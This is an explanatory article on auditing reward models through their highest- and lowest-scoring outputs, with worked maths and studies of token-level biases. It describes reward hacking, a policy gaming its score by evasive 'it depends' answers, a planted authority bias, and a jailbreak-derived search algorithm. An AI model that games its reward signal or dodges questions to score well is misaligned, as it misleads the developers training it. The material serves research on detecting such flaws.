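# Auditing reward models by examining the examples they rate most and least highly

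## What a reward model is and why auditors look at extreme examples

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response (in some systems, an image) and returns one number meant to represent how much people would prefer that output. Developers train the network on human judgments, then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the reward model provides the scores, developers don't have to ask a person to judge each of the many outputs generated during training.

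A reward model also passes mistakes along. If raters tended to pick longer answers regardless of content, the reward model may learn a spurious preference, meaning a consistent preference for an attribute that people do not want rewarded. A policy that uses such a flaw to raise its score without getting better is reward hacking. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how a reward signal biased toward creature words contributed to frequent mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers before staff found the cause. One way auditors look for such flaws in the reward model itself is to read examples: the outputs it scores highest and lowest, the training data behind a score, or pairs of outputs that differ in one respect.

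Human preference is no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others: automatic checks of math and coding answers, and rubrics, which are written criteria that a language model applies one by one before a program combines the results into a single number. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift toward generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge. This section explains learned models trained on pairwise preferences, which *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) still calls the typical arrangement.

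### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a rater preferred. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of four yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and the reward model's dataset covered some 33,000 prompts. The reward model started as a version of GPT-3 that they had already fine-tuned on written demonstrations. They removed its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into word probabilities, and had it output a single number instead.

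To get from pairs to numbers, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model then sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

This is the logistic function, usually written σ, applied to the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives about 55%, and a gap of 5 gives about 99%.

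Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

When the winner scores 5 points higher than the loser, the loss is about 0.007 and the pair has almost no further effect on the network. The loss is 0.6 when the winner scores only 0.2 higher and just over 5 when it scores 5 lower, so confident mistakes change the weights the most.

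This loss doesn't record why a rater chose as they did, so a model can lower it by rewarding any feature that correlates with winning, whether or not the rater cared about it. The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Accuracy measures how often the model is wrong, but not whether its errors are scattered or all in the same direction, which is mostly what an auditor wants to know.

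### From a score to a policy

In the second stage the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two models' output probabilities move apart, and a coefficient β sets how much it costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that best solves this trade-off:

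π(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The top of the scale matters so much because of the exponential. If one response scores 3 points above another, training multiplies its likelihood relative to the other by about 20 when β is 1, and by about 400 when β is 0.5. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, where they turn from average rankings to the ten highest-scoring words because they expect a trained policy to reflect those most.

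Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that doesn't change the policy's weights. The developer draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favor responses that the reward model scores highly. The low-scoring responses also matter, because training will teach the policy to avoid them and some of them may be good.

### Three kinds of inspection

Extreme-scoring examples are the outputs that a reward model ranks highest or lowest. Auditors can read them to find out what the model rewards or punishes, including things nobody thought to test for. They don't need a hypothesis beforehand, but they do need to notice what the examples have in common, which is harder than it sounds.

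An auditor who suspects that a particular attribute, such as flattery, affects the score can build counterfactual pairs, which are two outputs edited to differ only in that attribute. If the version with flattery scores higher, the auditor can attribute the difference to flattery, provided the edit changed nothing else. These pairs measure how much the chosen attribute changes the score, but they don't reveal other attributes that affect it.

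Auditors can also trace a score back to the training examples behind it. One way is to look up training neighbours, the training examples closest to a given output in the model's internal representation. Another is to compute an influence function, which estimates how the model's output or loss would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, compute it against a small validation set and stress that the choice of set determines what the method can find. For example, a set in which the concise answer wins can be used to find the training pairs that taught the model to favour length. Developers can use the results to identify labels to correct. Again, someone must already have a preference in mind to trace.

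Extremes therefore tend to come first in an audit, and two features of how reward models work make them easy to misread.

### Scores for different prompts do not share a scale

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to that prompt therefore changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. As a result, training on such pairs doesn't determine this constant, which can be different for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ by a term that depends only on the prompt, they give the same preferences and the same optimal policy. In the policy formula above, adding a constant to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor.

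Suppose an auditor has ten explanations of how soap works, all written for one prompt, and ten limericks about rain, all written for another. A second reward model gives the same scores as the original, except that it adds 10 to every limerick's score.

| | Soap explanations | Limericks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, original model | 1, 2, 3 … 10 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 … 9.5 |
| Places in the overall top ten | 5 | 5 |
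| Scores, second model | 1, 2, 3 … 10 | 10.5, 11.5, 12.5 … 19.5 |
| Places in the overall top ten | 0 | 10 |

In both models, each response to a given prompt scores 1 point higher than the next-best response, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%. But the second model's top ten are all limericks, including the worst one, and its bottom ten include the best explanation of soap. An auditor who read only that list might report a bias toward verse, even though the two models agree on every comparison that preference training could have taught them.

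Developers often fix one overall offset. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their reward model's scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. This sets a single zero point for the whole model but does not change the offsets between prompts.

The effect is large in real models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, took 378 prompts with four responses each from HelpSteer, a dataset of human helpfulness ratings, and used each of six open reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of the whole pool. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, which leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged, and selected again. Between 23% and 50% of the selected responses changed. On a sister dataset, HelpSteer2, between 34% and 64% of the variance in the models' scores was between prompts, although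 the human ratings barely varied between prompts. A list of the most extreme examples in a dataset may therefore reflect differences between prompts as much as differences between responses.

The same experiment suggests that the offsets are not pure noise. After the subtraction, the selected responses had lower human ratings for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Human ratings on HelpSteer vary by prompt, and the raw scores had evidently captured some of that variation. Three of the six models were trained on absolute ratings, with a loss that penalises wrong offsets. The other three were trained only on pairs, and the two largest drops in rating were among them, so their offsets carried useful information even though their loss did not require it. This is a reason to keep the raw scores when filtering training data. An auditor has a different problem, because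 a pair-trained model's loss does not distinguish meaningful offsets from meaningless ones.

Developers could fix this problem by having raters also compare responses to different prompts. The offsets would then no longer cancel, and the data would show how they relate to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory never required both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. For reward models trained in the usual way, the safe practice is to rank the responses to each prompt separately, then look for what the top-ranked responses share across many prompts.

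### Selecting high scores also selects high errors

Even within one prompt, the top of a ranking is an odd sample. Write

score = quality + error

where quality is what the score should have measured. A response can reach the top by being good or by benefiting from a large error, and those at the very top have usually had some of both. The phenomenon is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to break down once people select on it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.

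How much of an extreme score is error? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the answer for the case in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. With both averages set to zero,

expected quality at a given score = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and error has a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances are 1 and 0.25, and the fraction of score variance due to quality is 1/1.25, or 0.8. A response that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 2.4 and an expected error of 0.6, so on average a fifth of its score is error. If the error's standard deviation rises to 1, the fraction drops to a half, and a response that scores 3 has an expected quality and an expected error of 1.5 each. For negative scores the expected error is also negative, so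 the quality of a response that scores −3 is on average higher than its score.

Both cases are plausible. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate a reward model's noise to its accuracy. Under those assumptions, a model with an error of 0.5 orders 85% of random pairs correctly, and one with an error of 1 orders 75% correctly. InstructGPT's reward model was about 72% accurate. Its labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so some of its apparent mistakes came from noise in the labels, and its true error may have been smaller than the 72% figure suggests.

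The size of the error also depends on how many candidates the auditor searched. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the expected overestimate for the best of N items as √(V(1 − λ)) × m_N, where V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the score's variance that is true quality (0.8 and 0.5 in the two cases here), and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That last quantity grows slowly, staying below √(2 log N), a bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n sampling. In numbers:

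| Candidates | Top response, error s.d. 0.5: quality + error | Top response, error s.d. 1: quality + error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 + 0.34 | 1.09 + 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.24 + 0.56 | 1.77 + 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 + 0.72 | 2.29 + 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.44 + 0.86 | 2.72 + 2.72 |

The shares stay fixed while the amounts grow. This partly helps an auditor looking for errors, because the top of a long ranking is rich in them. But it is hard to tell what kind of error the examples show. If the model generally overrates bulleted lists, many top responses will have them. But ten top responses may also share bulleted lists because good answers to that prompt call for them, or because nearly all the candidates had them. Some of the error will follow no pattern that a reader could name, though readers will tend to see one anyway. Scoring the responses again does not help, because a reward model of this kind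 makes the same error each time.

Assuming a normal distribution is also optimistic, because it implies that quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues tested this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and training smaller reward models on its labels. As they selected harder on a small model's score, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell. Simple noise cannot cause such a fall, which they attributed mostly to outputs unlike anything in the training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer held.

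Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse a worse possibility in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are rare but not vanishingly so, and quality is not, then the expected quality of responses scoring above a threshold falls back to the average of all responses as the threshold rises. The highest scores would then be due almost entirely to error. Their measurements on two open reward models mostly suggested otherwise. For example, the scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also thought it unlikely that error and quality are independent in practice. The figures of one-fifth and one-half above assume that independence, so they are best taken as showing the direction of the effect and its rough size in a favourable case.

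### Highest among which candidates

A reward model's "highest-scoring" output is always the highest within some set of candidates, so the choice of set affects what an auditor can find.

An existing dataset is the easiest source of examples to use, but auditors can find only preferences for things it contains. If none of its responses includes a fabricated citation, ranking them can't reveal that the reward model favors fabricated citations. Samples from a policy are closer to what the reward model will score in training, at least at the start. They soon become outdated, because the policy moves toward whatever scores well and starts producing text that the early samples did not include.

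An auditor can score every possible output if the outputs are short enough. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) scored every token (a word or word fragment) in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-token answer. That meant about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Because the list is complete, the auditor can't have missed the highest-scoring one-token answer. But the smaller vocabulary already allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so for longer sequences the paper used a search algorithm that swaps tokens in and out to raise or lower the score.

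A search can find outputs that appear in no dataset or sample, including some that no policy is likely to produce. Kwa and colleagues searched for outputs that Starling rates highly and found a token sequence that scored 2.24, compared with a base level of 0.33 for the Llama chat model. The probability that the chat model would write that sequence was about e^−1,340, so best-of-n sampling would never find it. They also calculated that a policy trained with a KL penalty could gain far more reward in other ways while drifting the same amount from its starting model.

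## Scoring every possible one-word answer

In 2025 Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer, a method they named exhaustive token search. They call the highest-scoring answers optimal tokens and the lowest-scoring ones pessimal tokens. In a follow-up published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Christian and colleagues used the same method to find out where the models' preferences had come from.

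The ten models came from RewardBench, a public benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. Nine were in its top twenty in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. The largest had 27 billion. Four use Google's Gemma 2 as their base model, and six use a version of Meta's Llama 3.

Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The wording makes a one-word reply reasonable, but most of the vocabulary is still unsuitable, including word fragments, pieces of code, emoji, whitespace and control tokens.

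### The two ends of the list

Two of the models, called GRM-Gemma-2B and GRM-Llama-3B here for short, come from the same developer. Their extremes look very different.

| | GRM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | LOVE (4.59), felicity (4.47), sonder (4.22), Wonder (4.19), HOPE (4.16) | freedom (3.36), LOVE (3.25), LIFE (3.20), CONNECTION (2.97), imagination (2.84) |
| Among the lowest | words for rape and murder, "Hitler", racial and homophobic slurs (−9.3 to −9.6) | the code fragment ".assertFalse" (−11.44), "homosexuals" (−11.31), "jihadists" (−11.06), rows of comment symbols |

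"Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Few people would think to give it as an answer, and an auditor sampling from a policy would probably never see it.

Christian and colleagues describe the first model's top words as affectionate and interdependent, and the second's as more individualistic. They attribute the difference between the models' lowest-scoring answers to training objectives, arguing that low scores for violent words suggest training for harmlessness and low scores for stray code suggest training for helpfulness. That explanation looks doubtful because they note in the 2026 paper that the developer used the same preference data for both models. Much of the difference more likely comes from the base model.

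The other eight lists contain stranger entries. In one of Skywork's Llama-based models, "disputed" and "opinion" rank third and fourth, ahead of "happiness". Another Llama-based model gives its second-highest score to the control token that marks the end of a text. A third has the Persian words for "September" and "skin" among its twenty lowest tokens, and a Gemma-based model with 27 billion parameters has "airlines", "semesters" and "glanced" near the bottom, next to words for assault. It is hard to see what value these strange entries could express. The preference data may have hardly covered them, in which case their scores are mostly error.

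The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, but these levels mean little because preference training constrains only the differences between scores for the same prompt. The shapes of the distributions are more informative. All ten were positively skewed, with most tokens scoring low and a few scoring far above the rest, though skewness ranged from 0.07, which is almost symmetrical, to 1.76. Christian and colleagues suggest that this skew may suit a reward model's purpose, since fine distinctions matter most at the top of the scale. The question must also contribute to the skew, because only a small part of the vocabulary could answer it.

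### Asking for the worst thing instead

To see how much the ranking depended on the question, the team repeated the search with "best" and with "worst" in place of "greatest". Using "best" made little difference. Positive words tended to score higher as answers to the "greatest" and "best" questions, and negative words as answers to the "worst" question. The team measured sentiment with word lists such as AFINN-111, in which experts rated words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

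The models also distinguished more finely between words whose sentiment matched the question. Scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative words in eight of the ten models when the question used "greatest", and in nine when it used "best". Christian and colleagues compare this to a framing effect in people, who attend more to an option's advantages when asked which one to choose and more to its drawbacks when asked which one to reject. They suspect that the common practice of asking raters which response is better strengthens this effect, because a reward model may learn to distinguish between good answers more sharply than between bad ones. The evidence for the reverse effect is weaker, since only five of the ten models were more sensitive to negative words when the question was about the worst thing.

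Nor was the "worst" ranking simply the "best" ranking upside down. Some tokens scored well on both prompts, and many scored badly on both.

| Score as "best thing" | Score as "worst thing" | Typical tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | joy, love, kindness |
| Low | High | war, murder, cancer |
| High | High | depends, subjective, impossible |
| Low | Low | code fragments, profanities, names of groups of people |

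The third row is a small example of how reward hacking could arise, since a policy could get a decent score on either question by declining to answer it. The fourth row matters for interpreting the lowest-scoring words, as explained below.

The team also compared the scores with word frequencies from a large collection of written and spoken English. More common words scored significantly higher in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common than negative ones in English, which could explain part of this effect, so the team repeated the analysis while controlling for sentiment. The effect was then significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Sentiment may therefore explain much of the original effect for "best" and "greatest".

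Christian and colleagues think the rest may be leakage from the base model, which learned in pretraining to give common words a high probability. But a reward model could also learn to favor common words from human preference data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, describes earlier research that found a "typicality bias" in such data, meaning that raters favored familiar text. The frequency analysis cannot separate the raters' influence from the base model's.

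### A search for longer answers

For answers of more than one token, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had developed to find strings that make chatbots ignore their safety training. They changed its objective to search for very high or very low reward, and applied it to GRM-Gemma-2B. The algorithm begins with a string of fixed length, such as three copies of "x". At each step it uses the gradient, a measure of how the score would respond to small changes in each position, to pick promising token swaps. It tries them, then repeats from the new string.

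The best three-token answer the search found for the "greatest thing" prompt was "\*\* LIFE.", which scored 9.45. Another, "\*\* LOVE \*\*", scored 9.05. The plain word "LOVE" had scored 4.59, so two pairs of asterisks, the usual markup for bold text, added about 4.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference corresponds to a 99% chance that a rater would prefer the version with asterisks. The two "LOVE" answers are close to a counterfactual pair showing a spurious preference, although the search was not designed to test formatting.

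The longer results are barely grammatical. One high-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" mixes a phrase about authentic love with "Cheers friend!", and one for the worst thing includes "This famous response WINS!" Emoji are common, and so are statements that the question is subjective, which score especially well when the question asks for the worst thing. The lowest-scoring strings consist mostly of code.

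These strings show what raises or lowers the score, but they are no longer guaranteed to be the highest- or lowest-scoring ones. The algorithm can stop at a string that no single swap improves even though a better one exists, and the result depends on the starting string. A policy is also unlikely to write such strings, as with the improbable sequence Kwa and colleagues found for Starling.

### How the rankings compare with people's

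To compare the models with people as well as with one another, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things with Wikipedia pages, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and asks which they rank higher. The site turns these choices into ratings using the Elo system from chess. The dataset contained about 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 items by 12,515 users. The reward models scored each of these items as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

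The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Between a model and the human ranking, tau ranged from 0.22 to 0.39, with a mean of 0.29. Between two models, the mean was 0.55. Ignoring ties, these means correspond to agreement on about 65% and 78% of pairs. The reward models' rankings were therefore considerably closer to one another than to the ranking from the website's users.

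The models' highest-scoring answers varied. Five models scored "Unconditional love" highest, and others "Compassion" and "Imagination". One scored "Sports bra" highest, and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. An auditor who looked only at each model's top answer would find a sensible preference shared by the first five, but would probably learn nothing general from the last two.

The models agreed with people less about the lowest-rated items than about the highest-rated ones. The mean tau was 0.19 among the 100 items that people rated highest and 0.08 among the 100 they rated lowest, where the models' order had almost no relation to the human one. People put "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models ranked it much higher. The lower agreement fits the finding that reward models draw finer distinctions among good answers, and it is a reason to trust the exact order of the lowest-scoring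 tokens less than that of the highest-scoring ones.

The largest gaps between people and models concerned sex and identity. People ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, while the models ranked it 5,913th on average. For "Black people" the figures were about 203rd and 6,591st. The models also ranked the physical world lower than people did. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th.

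The human ranking is an imperfect standard. The users were volunteers who don't represent any population, they saw pictures, and they answered a looser question than the models did. The amount of data also varied by item, with "Evolution" appearing in 3,195 comparisons and the rapper Mac Miller in six. Still, a difference of more than 6,000 places is too large for the wording of a question to explain.

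### Low scores for the names of groups

An auditor who ran only the "greatest thing" search would find "homosexuals" near the bottom of GRM-Llama-3B's list and a plural noun for Black people near the bottom of GRM-Gemma-2B's, among words for rapists and murderers. The auditor might naturally conclude that the models had learned hostility toward these groups. The comparison with EloEverything seems to support this conclusion, but that comparison also used a positive question.

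An auditor who had run only the "worst thing" search could have reached the opposite conclusion, that the models had learned to protect these groups from insult. Group names score very low there too, which is correct, since naming a people as the worst thing ever is hateful.

Both results are needed to distinguish hostility from avoidance. A model that treated a group as something bad should give the group's name a low score as the best thing and a high score as the worst thing, as it does for "war". Christian and colleagues list the tokens with the most extreme sums of the two scores and those with the most extreme differences. The free constants don't affect either ranking.

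When tokens are ranked by their "best" score minus their "worst" score, the twenty lowest for each model are words such as "murder", "cancer", "genocide", "racism" and "slavery", with no group names among them for any of the ten models. When tokens are ranked by the sum of the two scores, many group names fall near the bottom for several models. GRM-Gemma-2B's lowest token is "Jews", followed by "Africans". Its lowest twenty also include "Whites" and "Germans", so the penalty is not limited to minorities. GRM-Llama-3B gives its lowest sum to "homosexual", with both "lesbians" and "Republicans" nearby, and one of Skywork's models ranks "Democrats" similarly low. The lowest-scoring two-token answers that the gradient search found for "greatest" and for "worst" also both contained the word "Jews".

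Avoidance of a topic therefore fits the scores better than hostility does. It does not explain the results for every model, since in some models the lowest sums belong to code or to ordinary words in Persian or Chinese. The published lists also show only twenty tokens at each end, so they could miss a milder hostility that lowered the scores of group names by less. Irrelevance to both questions does not explain why these names scored so low, because the vocabulary is full of irrelevant answers and the names scored below nearly all of them. Something in training must have lowered their scores in particular.

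Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn to penalize mentions of minorities from preference data meant to make models harmless. This data contains many offensive responses that raters rejected, and offensive responses often mention minorities, so a reward model can lower its training loss by penalizing the mention itself. Hate-speech detectors have similarly learned to flag harmless sentences containing words like "Muslim" or "mosque". The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it, which would require tracing the scores back to the preference pairs. They say that poor documentation of training data makes it difficult to attribute such behavior to particular choices.

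They also added up the log-probabilities that Gemma language models gave to each token as the best and as the worst thing, and taboo words did not gather at the bottom. This suggests that preference training causes reward models to rank those words lowest. The evidence is weak, though, because the least probable tokens in a language model are things like code symbols and fragments of foreign words, which leave little room at the bottom for anything else.

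A policy trained on such scores might also do harm by avoiding mention of a group even where the mention is appropriate, which Christian and colleagues call linguistic erasure. The strength of this effect is unknown. None of the prompts in either paper has a group's name as its correct answer, so the experiments don't show whether the penalty would still apply to a question such as who celebrates Passover.

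Evidence from full sentences also counts against a general hostility. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared scores for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of the same short text. Two of the five models they studied most closely were among Christian and colleagues' ten. The leading models scored the anti-stereotypical continuation higher for race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher for gender and profession. Averaging over all the categories largely cancelled these opposing tendencies, so a model could appear neutral when it wasn't. A list of isolated group names would not have revealed the gender result, because a stereotype links a group to an attribute and takes more than one word to express.

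### "Freedom" models and "love" models

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" in the first two models could have been a coincidence. In the 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested the contrast on the same ten models, using more questions and word lists that psychologists had validated. They wrote 54 prompts by varying the adjective, the scope ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and the request for a single word. Half asked about the best thing and half about the worst.

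The main word list covers agency and communion, which psychologists call the Big Two. Agency words concern individual goals and achievement, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion words concern relationships with others, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Choosing the categories beforehand keeps a reader from seeing a theme in the first few words and then noticing the words that fit it.

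On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on negative prompts. The effects were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference in averages divided by the typical spread) of 0.40 to 0.43. As with group names, the reversal matters because a model that scored communion words highly on both kinds of prompt might only be favoring words of that kind. Since the scores moved in opposite directions, they seem to reflect a judgment about what is good.

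A second word list, based on a theory of moral intuitions, gave less clear results. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed on negative prompts. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect how readily the models reward certain vocabulary rather than what they rate as good.

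The team also counted words of each kind among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

| Average number in the top ten | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Communion words | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency words | 0 | 2.33 |

The label "freedom models" exaggerates the difference. Llama-based models were distinct in having any agency words in their top ten, but they still had more communion words than agency words at the top. In the 2025 lists for "greatest thing", four of the six ranked a form of "love" first, one ranked "LIFE" first, and only GRM-Llama-3B ranked "freedom" first.

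These models differ in many ways besides their base, so the team trained its own reward models. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and gave both the same preference data and training settings. One set of models used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork's dataset, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a separate collection. The team saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the search on the saved copies.

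In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, and then stayed roughly constant for the remaining two thirds of training. Both models had moved toward each other. For example, the Gemma-based model raised its ranking of "choice" and lowered that of "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy". The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered, and mitigating the gap took about 100,000 pairs.

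That figure does not apply to every base model. The team also trained a reward model on a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, and it favored communion even more strongly than Gemma's. On Skywork data, its gap from the others didn't narrow during training and may have widened, and about 100,000 pairs of Unified Feedback didn't close it. The team also measured a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model from the developer of the GRM series, who had used more than 630,000 pairs, and still found a striking gap between them. But the GRM method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text while it learns preferences, which may also preserve the base model's leanings. The comparison therefore can't show that 630,000 pairs would be too few with ordinary training.

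### Comparing the base models directly

If the preferences came from the base models, they should be visible before any preference training. Christian and colleagues first ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by how likely each language model was to give them as an answer. The same split between Llama and Gemma appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained models.

They then looked for a way to run the full token search on the difference between two language models. The policy formula in Rafailov and colleagues' work makes this possible, because one can also solve it for the reward:

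r(x, y) = β × log(π₂(y given x) / π₁(y given x)) + a constant for prompt x

If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, the formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The tokens with the highest and lowest rewards should be those on which the two models differ most.

The raw log-ratio fills the extremes with junk tokens. It depends only on proportional change, so a rise from one in ten quadrillion to one in ten billion counts as huge, even though neither model is likely ever to produce that token. The following probabilities are invented to show the problem.

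| Token | Probability in Gemma (p) | Probability in Llama (q) | Raw log-ratio | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.43 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.1 | −0.44 |
| A code fragment | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 13.8 | 0.0000000007 |

The raw ratio puts the code fragment first by a wide margin. The last column multiplies each ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities:

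weighted log-ratio = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

A token now needs a noticeable probability in at least one of the models to reach either end of the list. On the real models, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 shared tokens, with a score of 0.50. "Love" ranked second to last at −0.39, and the markup for bold text ranked last. Some clutter remained, such as "That" and "Un" in second and third place, but the models do write these tokens. The team repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

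There are other ways to give less weight to rare tokens, and an analyst who tried several could choose the one that produced the most appealing list. To avoid this, the team planted a bias and checked which measures could recover it. They trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer positive prompts with one of ten words related to authority, including "obedience", "tradition" and "hierarchy". They then used eight candidate measures to compare the copy with the original on nine prompts kept out of training.

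Four measures placed all ten planted words in the top ten when the test used the same chat formatting as the training. Without matching formatting, the weighted log-ratio above and a version weighted only by the second model's probability tied for best. The team preferred the first because it is symmetrical, so swapping the two models only reverses the ranking. The test was a fair way to choose a measure, but it was easy. After 50 passes through the training examples, the altered model answered every test prompt with a planted word, so any measure that weights by that model's probabilities was bound to pick those words up, but a slight shift in values would be harder to detect.

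Weighting also discards information, because a token that remains improbable in both models can't reach the extremes, even if training has consistently raised its probability. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses these small rises. The method compares a model's predictions on many passages of ordinary text before and after further training, records which tokens gained most at each position, and counts how often each token appears among those gains. Training on documents about baking may make "cake" slightly more likely almost everywhere, including in passages about other subjects. In models with deliberately planted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases without anyone specifying what to look for. A rare token that jumps by accident at one position counts only once, so counting repetitions replaces much of the filtering that probability weights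 provide in the other method.

### From one word to a full response

The ranking of one-token answers is exact, but its implications for a policy are less certain. Neither paper trained a policy on the models it examined, and Christian and colleagues say it remains unclear how the effects would interact with the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The highest-scoring answers are also more relevant than the lowest-scoring ones. A policy might well answer "love" or "freedom", but it would almost never answer `.assertFalse`, so that answer's low score would rarely affect training.

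Studies of complete responses support the idea that the base model influences a reward model's scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for the source of their training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured whether scores rise when text is more predictable to a particular language model than to others. It explains such a link by noting that many preference datasets contain text from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, so a reward model may learn to recognize and reward their style. These studies concern familiarity and style, and do not show that a Llama-based reward model would favor a paragraph of advice that stresses independence over one that stresses family.

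The choice of question also limits the results. The 54 prompts vary in wording, but all ask for the best or worst thing. Larger changes to a prompt can affect scores a great deal. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether reward models could pick the more pleasant of two situations. One highly ranked model was right 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the prompt was a fixed general question, and 69% of the time when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation.

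Many of the flaws that auditors worry about, such as padding, lengthy flattery and invented sources, can't occur in a one-word answer. For preferences that do show up, such as the low scores for group names or the high scores for "freedom", the next step is to test whether the gap in scores remains in counterfactual pairs of full responses.

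## The highest and lowest rated images of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small model that scores an image by how much it predicts people would like it. It has scored more than two billion images, each of which is a complete output, unlike a one-word answer. LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, released the current version in 2022 and used it to select training images for generators such as Stable Diffusion. The predictor learned from ratings of single images instead of preference pairs, but researchers use its scores much as they use a reward model's, for example to compare generators or to steer one toward better pictures.

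### From ratings to a filter

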